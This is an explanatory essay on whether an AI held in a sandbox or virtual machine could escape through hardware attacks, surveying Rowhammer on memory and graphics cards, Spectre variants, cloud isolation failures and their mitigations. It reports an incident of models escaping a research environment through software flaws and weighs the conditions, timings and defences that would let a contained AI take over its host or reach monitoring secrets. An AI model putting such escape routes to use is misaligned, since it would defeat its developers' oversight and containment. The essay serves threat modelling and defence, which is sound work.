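These studies measured numbers inside models, not effects on hardware. In a conventional model, the chip runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the activations are. Different activations may slightly change how much power the chip uses, because circuits use different amounts for different numbers. But an attack based on this would probably need the precise aim and timing that the 25 models lacked. A text-only hardware attack isn't impossible in principle, and models may gain finer control over their activations, but no one has shown that such control can change a stored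 bit or reveal a secret through the hardware.

### Models that run code are now common

This matters less if the model can run code anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a research environment through software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had set out to give agents a usable computer, with tools that included Python, a web browser, a way to install software and a shell, which is a text interface for giving commands to the operating system. An agent needs tools like these to write a program, test it and correct its mistakes.

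OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of job before deciding whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

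The new rules require stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model. They also cover software that a model could compromise through its output alone, a weakness vLLM had. After a model gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error, OpenAI paused training again and tested its defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company found a similar flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that let an attacker run code by sending malicious data. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

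OpenAI still lets its models run code, but its technical report requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run inside virtual machines. Lipp and colleagues note, however, that earlier researchers carried out Rowhammer attacks from inside virtual machines on rented cloud computers. An AI working under OpenAI's rules can therefore run code, which is the starting point for most hardware attacks. Whether it could carry out such an attack depends on the physical machine that hosts the virtual machine.

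## What does a Rowhammer attack need from its target?

The engineer in the 2022 forum discussion listed eight conditions for a Rowhammer attack. An attacker can meet some of them by learning more about the machine, but others depend on how its owners built and configured it. Since 2025, attacks on graphics processors have made several conditions easier to meet.

### How one row disturbs another

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip must open the whole row, which drains the cells into a buffer and then recharges them. Seaborn and Dullien explain that each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, so that a little charge leaks into or out of their cells. If a program opens a row often enough before the next refresh restores the charge, a neighbouring cell may change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

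The problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cite measurements of how many openings it takes to cause an error: about 139,000 in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. On the graphics card they attacked, the weakest cells changed after about 12,300 openings. Their program could open a single row about 16,000 times between refreshes, only about 3,700 more than it needed.

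Some memory cells flip much more easily than others, and a cell that has flipped once tends to flip again when hammered the same way. An attacker can therefore look for these cells in memory its own program is allowed to use, and exploit them later.

### How one wrong bit can give control of a machine

Each program on an ordinary computer uses its own private set of addresses. The operating system keeps a page table for each program, which records where each block of the program's data is in physical memory. The processor uses this table whenever the program reads or writes memory. Programs can't edit their own page tables, because a program that could would be able to reach any memory in the machine.

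But a page table is stored in memory, so Rowhammer can change it. Suppose one entry places a block of the program's data at location 8, which is 1000 in binary. If the third bit flips, the number becomes 1010, and the entry now points to location 10. The program can read and write whatever is there, because the table permits it. This is usually of little use, but if location 10 contains one of the program's own page tables, the program can edit that table to give itself access to all of physical memory without any more bit errors.

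In their 2015 demonstration, Seaborn and Dullien made this outcome likely by filling most of the memory with page tables, so that a changed entry would probably point to one. Filling three gigabytes took about three seconds. Their program ignored weak cells in unhelpful positions, such as those that would direct an entry to memory the machine didn't have. Once it controlled a page table, it gained administrator rights by altering another program that runs with them.

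The Rowhammer escape from the Native Client sandbox changed an instruction after the sandbox had checked it, which let the program jump to instructions that the check would have rejected. Only about 13% of the possible bit flips were useful for this, but the program could read its own code to see which flips had happened and keep trying until it got a useful one.

Seaborn and Dullien ran the page-table attack on a machine with plenty of free memory. They warned that the attack might need further work on a heavily loaded machine or from inside a tighter sandbox.

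### The engineer's eight conditions

The table shows what each condition requires and whether two kinds of machine are likely to meet it. "AI cluster" means the servers on which a developer runs large models and the code those models write. Clusters differ, so the last column is a judgement about typical ones.

| Condition | What can satisfy it | Rented cloud server | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
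| Known hardware | Information or experiment | Yes | Usually |
| Known software | Information or experiment | Yes | Partly |
| Known location to change | Experiment and skill, if the memory has weak cells | On some models | Unproven on most data-centre graphics cards |
| Attacker's code runs on the target | Only the target's design | Yes | Yes, if the model has tools that run code |
| Enough uninterrupted time | The target's design, though better methods need less time | Yes | Often |
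| No fast memory scrubbing | Mostly the target's design | Usually | Usually |
| No redundant machines | Only the target's design | Yes | Yes |
| No crash | Skill and the target's design | Partly | Partly |

An attacker needs to know which addresses belong to neighbouring rows of memory, and manufacturers often keep this secret. NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics processors used for AI, hides the arrangement even from a machine's administrator. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar worked it out by measuring how long different memory accesses took. Seaborn and Dullien found that they could sometimes manage without knowing the arrangement. On one of their machines, two addresses picked at random had a 1 in 16 chance of being in the same section of memory, which was high enough for trial and error to work. An attacker who can run experiments may therefore need very little documentation.

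**Known software.** An attacker also has to know where the operating system or the graphics card's driver software puts its page tables. Human researchers have generally learned this on machines they fully controlled. For *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues modified NVIDIA's driver to reveal the tables' locations. For *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues extended a debugging tool for the same purpose, after errors in an older tool had misled them for several weeks. Neither team needed the modified software for the attack itself.

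A contained AI probably won't have a spare machine with administrator rights, so it would find this research harder than the human teams did. But it might not have to repeat the research, because the teams' findings apply to other machines with the same driver and a similar card, and Lin, Yan and colleagues have published their code.

**The attacker needs a known location to change.** Most bit errors are useless to an attacker. Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of the ones they found, because an error had to fall in the right part of a page-table entry and far enough from the attacker's own data. They then had to get the driver to put a page table on top of the weak cell. Inventing a way to do this took ingenuity, but the method is now fast and repeatable because the driver places its tables so predictably. An attacker can't create weak cells through ingenuity, though, and one of the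 17 RTX A6000 cards that Hu and colleagues tested produced no errors.

A contained AI can use Rowhammer against a graphics processor only if it can run code on that processor. An agent may be able to run Python in a sandbox while the model that controls the agent runs on separate servers. If the sandbox has no graphics processor, the agent cannot start any of these attacks from there.

A Rowhammer attack needs **uninterrupted time**. The engineer estimated that an attack takes from minutes to days. Sharing a machine may not interrupt the attack enough to stop it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar point out that some cloud services let users take turns on a graphics processor, by default for 250 milliseconds each. This is about ten refresh periods, and they found it long enough to cause errors.

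Better methods can also reduce the time an attack needs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a complete takeover of an RTX A6000 took 21.9 hours with the original GPUHammer technique from 2025 and about a minute with the new one. A time limit of a few hours would therefore have stopped the older attack but not the newer one.

**The target must not scrub its memory quickly.** Scrubbing means reading through memory at regular intervals and repairing errors before they accumulate. It depends on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. A small satellite controller can scrub all its memory very quickly, but a server has far more memory, and some published attacks assume that scrubbing takes hours. Scrubbing that slow can't help if several bits in one group change within a fraction of a second.

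Owners don't always switch error correction on. In their work on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out graphics cards with it off by default. The companies had a commercial reason to leave it off, because error correction can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory.

**The machine must not crash.** Changing bits more or less at random will often crash a machine before the attacker gains anything. Testing for weak cells in advance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Error correction can increase it. On the graphics cards in the GPUThor experiments, an error that the hardware detects but can't repair stops every program on the card, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it.

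Someone attacking a rented server may be able to restart it after a crash and try again. A contained AI that crashes its own machine may lose its work and attract its developers' attention, so this condition is probably stricter for an AI.

### How much does redundancy help?

Contrary to the engineer's argument, a simple calculation suggests that Rowhammer can defeat three computers that vote on a result, but that it takes much longer.

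Suppose an attack makes the needed change on one machine with probability p = 0.01 per attempt. Against a single machine, it takes 100 attempts on average. To win the vote, the attacker needs the same change on at least two of the three machines at once. There are three possible pairs, and all three machines might also change together, so the probability is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

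This comes to about 3,360 attempts on average, 34 times as many. At one attempt a minute, the attack would take more than two days instead of less than two hours. In that time, the vote would also have revealed about 99 cases of a single machine disagreeing with the other two, which should be ample warning for anyone watching.

Voting helps most against an unreliable attack:

| Chance of success on one machine | Average attempts, one machine | Average attempts, three machines voting |
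|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | About 334,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | About 3,360 |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that success on one machine makes success on another no more or less likely. Real machines may share a power supply and a room, so conditions that favour errors on one could favour them on all three. An attacker who can test the machines beforehand might find a weak cell in each, and since weak cells tend to change repeatedly, p could then be far higher than 0.01. A changed bit also stays changed until something overwrites it, so if the machines compare results only occasionally, the attacker doesn't have to change bits in two machines at the same moment.

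Weak cells are in different places on different chips, which helps the defender because an attacker might never find two machines on which the same useful change is possible.

Cloud companies and AI developers rarely protect ordinary jobs this way, because running everything three times would roughly triple the cost. A large AI cluster contains thousands of processors, but they mostly do different parts of the work, so there are no duplicate results to vote on. Voting also protects only the result, so it wouldn't stop a program on one machine from reading a secret in that machine's memory.

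### Attacks on graphics processors

When the engineer wrote the list in 2022, nobody had published a Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Five have appeared since. The table gives the error counts each team reported, which aren't directly comparable because the teams tested different amounts of memory for different lengths of time.

| Attack | Cards with errors | Errors found | Access gained |
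|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 8 in four sections of memory | Could damage another program's data |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte | All memory on the card and the computer |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Administrator rights on the computer |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | About 45 per gigabyte | Administrator rights on the computer |
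| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 per gigabyte | Administrator rights, even with error correction on |

In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each section of memory. They damaged image-recognition models belonging to another user of the same card, but did not use their eight errors to take over the machine. A single changed bit in one model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. A contained AI could not have used this damage to get out.

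The attacks published in 2026 went much further by changing page tables. A graphics processor keeps its page tables in its own memory, and each entry has a field that shows whether the data is on the card or in the computer's main memory. An attacker who controls one of these tables can therefore access main memory too. Hu and colleagues used this to read and write all of a computer's main memory, which took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for a usable weak cell.

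In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the directory that records where the page tables are, one level above the tables themselves. They also showed that the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, was vulnerable. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they caused 1,171 errors on that card and 202 on the A6000, which the article calls the RTX 6000. The demonstration on the RTX 3060 ended with a command window with full administrator rights.

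GDDRHammer and GeForge could reach main memory only if the computer's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card may access. Schneier on Security reports that it is off by default in the computer's basic settings, so this condition is not very demanding. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still lets the card write to some memory that the graphics driver uses, and Lin and colleagues put false data there. The driver runs with high privileges and relied on that data, so errors in the driver gave the attacker control of the computer.

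Error correction would have stopped all four of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. GPUThor was the first to get past it on a graphics card. Lin and colleagues changed so many bits that two or three were sometimes in the same small group. With error correction on, they tested four sections of memory on an RTX A6000 and found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair. Another error involved three changed bits, which the card miscorrected without detecting the mistake.

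The attacker could also use the detected errors, because the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacking program, and in that time the program could use the changed page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. Preparation took about four days because the team first had to locate the weak cells without causing a crash. The attack itself took less than two minutes.

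According to OSG (2026), an organisation that coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA's updated advice still recommends error correction, but as one of several protections. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host computer. The experiments mostly support this, since the attacks based on detected errors needed the IOMMU to be off. But Lin and colleagues also gained administrator rights with both error correction and the IOMMU on, using the single error that the card had failed to detect. This shows that the combination can fail, but one error on one card doesn't show that it often will.

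The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack's code. Publication makes it much easier for anyone with the same cards to know the hardware, the software and the memory location to change, because they don't have to rediscover these details.

### Would these attacks work on an AI cluster?

These teams caused errors only on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020, that use GDDR6 memory. The largest AI models usually run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The GPUHammer tests produced no errors on an A100, an Ampere data-centre card with HBM. The much more powerful GPUThor tests produced none on the A30, another such card. Hu and colleagues also found no errors on eight cards from Ada, a newer generation.

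This doesn't prove that the other cards are safe. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which researchers used special equipment to cause errors in HBM2, an older form of HBM, after opening a row about 20,000 times. Cells in this kind of memory can therefore fail, and the attacks on these cards may have failed only because the cards' built-in defences can handle the access patterns the teams tried. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several newer generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are common in AI data centres.

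An AI running code on an unprotected RTX A6000 could perhaps escape its restrictions with a published exploit. On a typical data-centre card, it would need a variant that nobody has demonstrated. It might instead attack the server's main memory, which researchers have been attacking for more than ten years, but that memory has different defences.

Virtual machines add another barrier. Lin and colleagues concentrated on graphics cards connected directly to a computer, or shared between containers, which are sandboxes that share an operating system. An AI that took over that operating system could escape its container. If the operating system ran inside a virtual machine, the AI would still have to break out of the virtual machine, even with full administrator rights.

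## Do standard mitigations leave only novel attacks?

Many published hardware attacks no longer work on an up-to-date machine, because manufacturers and software developers have added mitigations. Some people conclude that an AI could escape through hardware only by discovering something new. Set out exactly, the argument is:

1. Mitigations stop every published exploit.
2. Contained AIs run on machines that have those mitigations.
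3. So an AI that escapes through hardware must use a novel attack, one that rests on a physical effect or design flaw nobody has described.

Both premises are too strong, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were true, because an unpublished attack may be a variant that reuses a known physical effect.

### Defences against Rowhammer

Memory chips' main built-in defence against Rowhammer errors is targeted refresh. The chip checks for rows that a program opens unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. This works only if the chip identifies the right rows, and it has room to track only a few.

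In 2020, researchers in Amsterdam and Zurich published TRRespass, an attack that opened many rows so that the chip lost track of some. It caused errors in 13 of 42 DDR4 memory modules, a type that manufacturers had advertised as free of the problem. A year later, the Blacksmith attack opened different rows at different rates and caused errors in all 40 DDR4 modules tested.

DDR5, the next generation, has stronger defences. In September 2025, a team from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5 modules made by SK Hynix. The modules' targeted refresh monitored some moments in its cycle much less closely than others. The team timed their accesses to those moments and caused errors in all 15 modules they tried. They gained administrator rights on a desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the machine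 by about 8%. The result is weak evidence about memory from other manufacturers, whose defences may work differently.

Error-correcting memory is reliable only if an attacker can't change three bits in the same small group. In 2018, researchers in Amsterdam used an attack called ECCploit to show that three changed bits could pass unnoticed on servers with older DDR3 memory. Correcting an error made a read slightly slower, which helped them find weak cells without crashing the machine. GPUThor has since defeated error correction on a graphics card. Scrubbing, which periodically checks memory and corrects errors, is usually too slow to help against a fast attack.

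A more recent addition to the DDR5 standard counts how often each row is opened, which should remove the guesswork that TRRespass and its successors exploited. Memory already installed can't gain this feature through an update.

This record came up in September 2025 on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The thread was about a disputed Rowhammer attack on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Jacob Bachmeyer doubted a proposed fix because so many "proper solutions" to Rowhammer had already failed. Peter Gutmann, of the University of Auckland, replied that the failures didn't matter, because Rowhammer was an attack "that no (real-life) attacker has ever used". He thought none ever would, since attackers had millions of easier methods, such as tricking people into revealing their passwords.

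Obenour (2025), in *CVE-2023-51767*, replied by suggesting that hardware might at some point become the weakest link for attackers trying to escape from virtual machines. Gutmann's claim about the past fits the public record, but his prediction assumes that attackers will always have easier options, and an AI inside a well-built virtual machine may have few.

### How Spectre works

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from memory. So when a program reaches a branch, a point where its next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the next step and carries on instead of waiting.

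Suppose a program keeps a list of 100 items and checks that a requested position is on the list before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests position 5,000. The processor again predicts success and reads whatever is stored there, which may be part of a password. It soon detects the mistake and discards the result.

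But the program's next instruction may have used the secret value to choose a second place in memory to read. That read leaves a copy in the cache, which makes reading the same place again unusually quick. By timing such reads, the attacker can work out which place the program chose, and therefore the secret value. The attack needs both the forbidden read and the second read, whose location depends on the secret.

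Another version, Spectre v2, exploits the branch predictor, the part of the processor that predicts where a program will go next. Some branches jump to an address that the program computes as it runs, so the predictor records where such branches went before. An attacker can train it so that the kernel, the core of the operating system, briefly jumps to instructions that leak data. Because the kernel can usually read all of the machine's memory, almost any secret on the machine may be at risk.

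Developers can protect a dangerous check by making the processor wait for its result, or by changing the requested position so that a wrong guess reads something harmless, but they first have to find every dangerous check. Browser makers also tried to hide the timing differences by making clocks less precise. Mcilroy and colleagues explain that this is inadequate because a program can recover some of the lost precision, build a clock from shared memory, or enlarge the difference until even a coarse clock can detect it.

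Many other early defences had similar limits. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), several blocked only one method of recovering the leaked data, so an attacker could switch to another, as Kocher and colleagues had foreseen. Others only made the attacker repeat the attack more times.

### Clearing the branch predictor

Most defences against Spectre v2 either clear the branch predictor's state or stop one program's training of the predictor from affecting another program. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, traces how attackers have repeatedly got around these defences.

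Developers first replaced the vulnerable branches with return instructions, whose predictions they could clean just beforehand. The Retbleed attack defeated this in 2022. On AMD processors, developers responded by cleaning the predictions whenever a program handed control to the kernel. This protected the kernel only if attackers couldn't corrupt the predictor again while the kernel was running, which the Inception attack did in 2023. AMD then adopted a defence that cleans the prediction immediately before every return, leaving only about two instructions between the cleaning and the return.

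Trujillo and Yan of MIT found a way to attack during the gap. Computers constantly pause their work to handle interrupts, such as the signal that a timer has expired, and Linux lets ordinary programs set timers. If an interrupt arrives in the gap, the kernel can corrupt the prediction again while handling it. MIT News explains that some gap will always exist because the cleaning and the use of a prediction can't happen at the same instant.

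Hitting such a short gap takes many attempts. With the most suitable kernel operation that Trujillo and Yan found, an interrupt arrived at a useful moment about 2% of the time. Clubic reports that the researchers' test computer had an AMD Ryzen 7 4700G, a Zen 2 processor, and ran Linux with its default Spectre v2 protections on. The attack read the kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes a second, with 91.97% accuracy.

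AMD published a bulletin on 6 August 2026 covering its Zen 1 to Zen 4 designs, and Linux developers released a fix the same day. Trujillo and Yan also caused wrong predictions on Intel processors, but they didn't build a complete attack there, which would have needed suitable instructions in the kernel. Intel writes in its security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) that its existing guidance covers related attacks and that it plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan point out that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default mitigations don't prevent the technique. This is a clear but limited exception to the first premise, because the technique is public and unmitigated on some Intel processors, but nobody has published a working exploit for them.

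Hardware barriers have failed as well. Modern processors label each prediction with the privilege level it belongs to, so that an ordinary program can't train the kernel's predictions. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi showed that the label can be wrong if the processor switches privilege levels during the slight delay before its predictor updates.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The repair works only if the manufacturer gets the update right and the owner installs it. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack on two Intel designs whose command for erasing predictions left some in place because of faulty microcode.

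*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the VUSec security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes another kind of leftover prediction. It examines just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. These compilers often put new code in memory that held old code. The processor may still use an old prediction of where a branch leads and briefly jump to that address in the new code. The address may now be just past a safety check, or in the middle of an instruction, where the processor decodes the bytes as different instructions.

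VUSec's working attack leaked 8 bytes a second from the Linux kernel on modern Intel processors, despite all the mitigations in use. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in three to five minutes. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 kilobytes a second, but as the expected leakage rate on one Intel design, so the 8-byte figure is a better guide to what the complete attack achieved.

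The group made less progress elsewhere. They estimated that an attack on the Firefox browser could leak tens of bytes a second, but turning it into a complete exploit would take more work. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, routine memory management erased the leftover predictions before the attack could use them. Linux developers added fixes in July, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, so Linux users with current software were already safe when the attack became public at the end of September 2026.

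### How much can such an attack steal?

The table converts the reported speeds into the time needed to read a gigabyte (a billion bytes) or a 32-byte encryption key. For comparison, it includes an attack that Google Project Zero published in January 2018, before most of the mitigations existed. That attack read the host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine.

| Attack | Bytes a second | Time for a gigabyte | Time for a 32-byte key |
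|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, from a virtual machine | 1,500 | 7.7 days | 0.02 seconds |
| TONTOU | 5.47 | 5.8 years | 6 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse, working attack | 8 | 4 years | 4 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse, expected rate | 5,700 | 2 days | Under 0.01 seconds |

A key that takes six seconds to read is useful only if every byte is correct. If the accuracy of 91.97% applies to each byte, and errors in different bytes are independent, the chance of reading all 32 correctly is:

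0.9197³² ≈ 0.07

The chance of reading the whole key correctly in one pass is only 7%, but an attacker can read it more than once. Reading each byte five times and keeping the value that appears at least three times would raise the chance to about 86% and take half a minute. Repeated reads would help less if the attack tended to misread the same bytes every time.

Finding the secret takes much longer than reading it. The TONTOU attack would have needed about 93 years to read all 16 gigabytes of its test machine's memory. Linux also places its data at random addresses to hinder attackers, and Trujillo and Yan needed a median of 548 seconds to find these addresses. Their search for the file of password hashes took 18 minutes on average and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. VUSec shortened the search by following the kernel's records from one running program to the next until it reached the right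 one.

An attacker also has to recover the password from its hash, usually by guessing passwords and checking whether each one's hash matches. The hash of a long random password is almost useless. Leaks at these speeds therefore threaten containment most when the machine holds a short secret that works immediately, such as a key that gives access to another computer.

### Not sharing machines

Spectre can leak only what is on the machine, so developers can reduce the danger by keeping untrusted programs and valuable secrets on separate machines. Cloud companies can't rely on this, because they rent parts of the same machine to different customers. They depend on virtual machines to keep those customers apart.

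*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, tested that separation on Google's and Amazon's commercial clouds. With the companies' permission, the researchers rented ordinary virtual machines and used one to attack another. They received no inside information about either company's systems.

They started from L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors that researchers discovered in January 2018. It lets a program in a virtual machine speculatively read any data in the innermost cache of the processor core it is using. A complete software fix would slow the machine too much, so cloud companies instead clear that cache at certain times and avoid running different customers' programs on the same core at once. But the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, still shares the core with them.

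Hertogh and colleagues found code in the hypervisor that performed only the first step of a Spectre attack, the forbidden read. Developers had left such code alone because it reveals nothing without the second step. But the read was enough to bring another virtual machine's data into the cache, where L1TF exposed it.

On Google's cloud, stealing a web server's private encryption key from another virtual machine took 15 hours on average. VUSec, whose members did most of the work, said in its disclosure report that Google customers' data was at direct risk. On Amazon's cloud, the same method revealed only non-sensitive data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor doesn't keep customers' sensitive data within its own reach. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks. Google paid the team more than $150,000 and added a broader defence, and Linux developers removed the code that made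 the forbidden read possible.

Rain is strong evidence that mitigating two flaws separately can leave a machine open to an attack that combines them. It is weaker evidence about AI clusters, which probably contain few processors old enough to have L1TF. But the VMScape attack showed that newer processors still don't fully separate the predictions of virtual machines from those of the host, according to Semiconductor Engineering's summary of the research, *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

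Some services separate their customers much less than virtual machines do. Cloudflare Workers runs small programs from different customers in one process. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack on it that used a remote clock to measure time. The attack stole a login token from another program at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast as earlier attacks on the service. The attacking program could run for more than 20 hours, despite a limit of 30 seconds of processor time. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

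A developer who gives a contained AI its own machine puts other customers' secrets out of its reach. The host's own secrets, including any passwords the monitoring software uses, remain within reach unless the developer moves them elsewhere.

The Hacker News reports that StackWarp, an attack German researchers disclosed in January 2026, lets someone who controls a host computer tamper with a confidential virtual machine running on it. AMD designed these virtual machines to be safe even from their host. The attack affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs, and AMD released microcode fixes for its main server processors in July and October 2025. An AI inside a virtual machine can't use StackWarp to get out, because it would need control of the host first. An AI that had already taken over the host might use it against a monitoring program that developers had put in a confidential virtual machine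 to protect it.

### Do contained AIs run on mitigated machines?

The second premise depends on the people who run the machines. Mitigations can slow a computer considerably, and someone who expects to run only trusted programs has a reason to switch them off. The owner of the computer in the Trail of Bits test had switched them off. Some protections are also off by default, including one in Linux that makes it harder to hide instructions inside just-in-time compiled code. VUSec got around that one anyway.

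Updates don't protect a machine until its owner installs them. The Linux fix for Branch Target Reuse was public for nearly three months before VUSec announced the attack, and a server that nobody had updated since June was vulnerable throughout. The fix also gave anyone who studied it a clue to the flaw.

Careful developers can do much better than this. A company testing a model it considers dangerous may well update every machine first and leave all the protections on. But *SpecIBT* (2026) observes that the Linux kernel still sometimes falls to Spectre attacks after years of work by many developers, and suggests that projects with fewer resources do worse. It attributes the failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between speed and security, and overly optimistic assumptions. Wikner's microcode flaw, Rain and TONTOU are good examples of these three causes, in that order. Outsiders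 can rarely check which protections an AI developer uses, so the second premise is best treated as a goal for developers rather than a fact about them.

### Most attacks on mitigated machines are variants

Suppose every contained AI did run on a machine where no published exploit worked. It would then need an unpublished attack, but this could still rest on an effect that researchers understand well. Most of the recent attacks have been of this kind:

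| Attack | What researchers already knew | What was new | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRRespass, Blacksmith, Phoenix | Rowhammer errors | Patterns of access that targeted refresh misses | Variant |
| GPUThor | Rowhammer errors on graphics cards | Enough errors to defeat error correction | Variant |
| Rain | L1TF and incomplete Spectre code | Combining them on a commercial cloud | Variant |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Spectre v2 | Delayed updates that mislabel predictions | Variant |
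| TONTOU | Spectre v2 and Inception | Interrupts that arrive after cleaning | Variant |
| Branch Target Reuse | Spectre v2 | Predictions that outlast the code | Variant |
| StackWarp | Earlier attacks on confidential virtual machines | An undocumented control in AMD processors | Arguably novel |

The classification involves some judgement. Other researchers had already suggested combining the two weaknesses used in Rain, so it is close to a published attack. Trujillo and Yan present TONTOU as a new class of attack, and a reader could reasonably call it novel. It counts as a variant here because attacks had been using mistrained predictions to leak data since 2018, and the complete attack reused Inception's method of corrupting those predictions. The table also covers only published attacks, which may not be typical.

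If every newly discovered flaw in a defence counts as a novel attack, the original argument's conclusion is close to true. But it then gives little support to the idea that escape takes superhuman insight, because a doctoral student and a professor discovered TONTOU.

Mitigations still raise the ability an AI needs, from repeating a published exploit to finding a variant. But installing every update doesn't rule out such a variant. In January 2026, a Zen 2 computer with every available mitigation was vulnerable to TONTOU, which hardly anyone knew about. Trujillo and Yan reported it to AMD on 5 February, and the fix came out six months later. Computers that are fully up to date in December 2026 are probably vulnerable to other, unpublished variants.

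## How were the known attacks discovered, and could an AI have found them?

To escape through hardware, an AI on a fully mitigated machine has to find an unpublished attack, so it matters how people found the known ones. Researchers found Rowhammer by measuring a fault that memory engineers already knew about, and Spectre by combining ideas that had been in print for years.

### From memory fault to attack

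Memory engineers have long known that crowded cells can disturb each other, and by 2012 Intel was seeking patents on ways to protect rows from repeated access. Seaborn and Dullien cite an industry report whose title calls row hammer a "known failure mechanism" in DDR3 memory. In 2014, Kim and colleagues used programmable test equipment to measure disturbance errors across many modules, then showed that an ordinary program could cause them on an ordinary computer. They thought that "with some engineering effort" someone could use the errors to take control of a machine, but they left that work to others.

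Seaborn and Dullien took it up and had two working attacks within about nine months. The only equipment they needed was a selection of laptops, but they also had relevant experience. Dullien was a reverse engineer. Seaborn had worked on Native Client and had broken out of it before, which is why he chose it as the first target. When they lacked documentation, they experimented. On one laptop, for example, they estimated the distance between neighbouring rows by looking at where errors were most common.

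They also published open questions, including whether normal memory reads could cause errors without the special instruction that empties the cache. If so, they warned, JavaScript on a web page might be able to cause them too. Gruss and colleagues showed later that year that it could. An AI that reads the literature would find many open questions of this kind.

### How several teams found Spectre and Meltdown

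Meltdown, an attack related to Spectre, reads the operating system's protected memory. It works because the affected processors briefly used forbidden data before enforcing the rule against reading it. Both attacks depend on processors running instructions ahead of time, which common designs had done since the mid-1990s.

The theory behind these attacks accumulated slowly. *μRL* (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025) traces it to Paul Kocher's discovery that the time a calculation takes can reveal a secret. That led to attacks that time the cache. Other researchers learned to extract secrets from the branch predictor, and to use both components as covert channels, often just to prove that a leak existed and measure its speed. By 2017, all the parts of Spectre were public, but nobody had publicly combined them by making a processor handle a secret during a wrong guess and then reading the trace it left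 in the cache.

Several researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown at almost the same time. Jann Horn of Google Project Zero and a group led by Kocher independently discovered Spectre. Horn, working alone, and two other groups discovered Meltdown. They disclosed both in January 2018. Horn later said he had started reading Intel's processor manuals to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written, not to look for vulnerabilities.

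Luck probably affected who found the flaws first more than whether anyone would find them. The flaws had existed for about twenty years, and then several experts who had read much of the same research found them within months of each other. This suggests that earlier work had made the discovery possible. Most of the experiments take only an ordinary computer and a precise way to measure time, so the experts didn't need secret documents or a laboratory.

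### Are these just the attacks that humans could find?

Humans found Rowhammer and Spectre, so finding attacks like these does not require superhuman insight. But the known attacks are a biased sample, because they include only those that humans managed to find. Processors may contain exploitable effects too obscure for any human to find, and we could not learn about them from the history of human discoveries.

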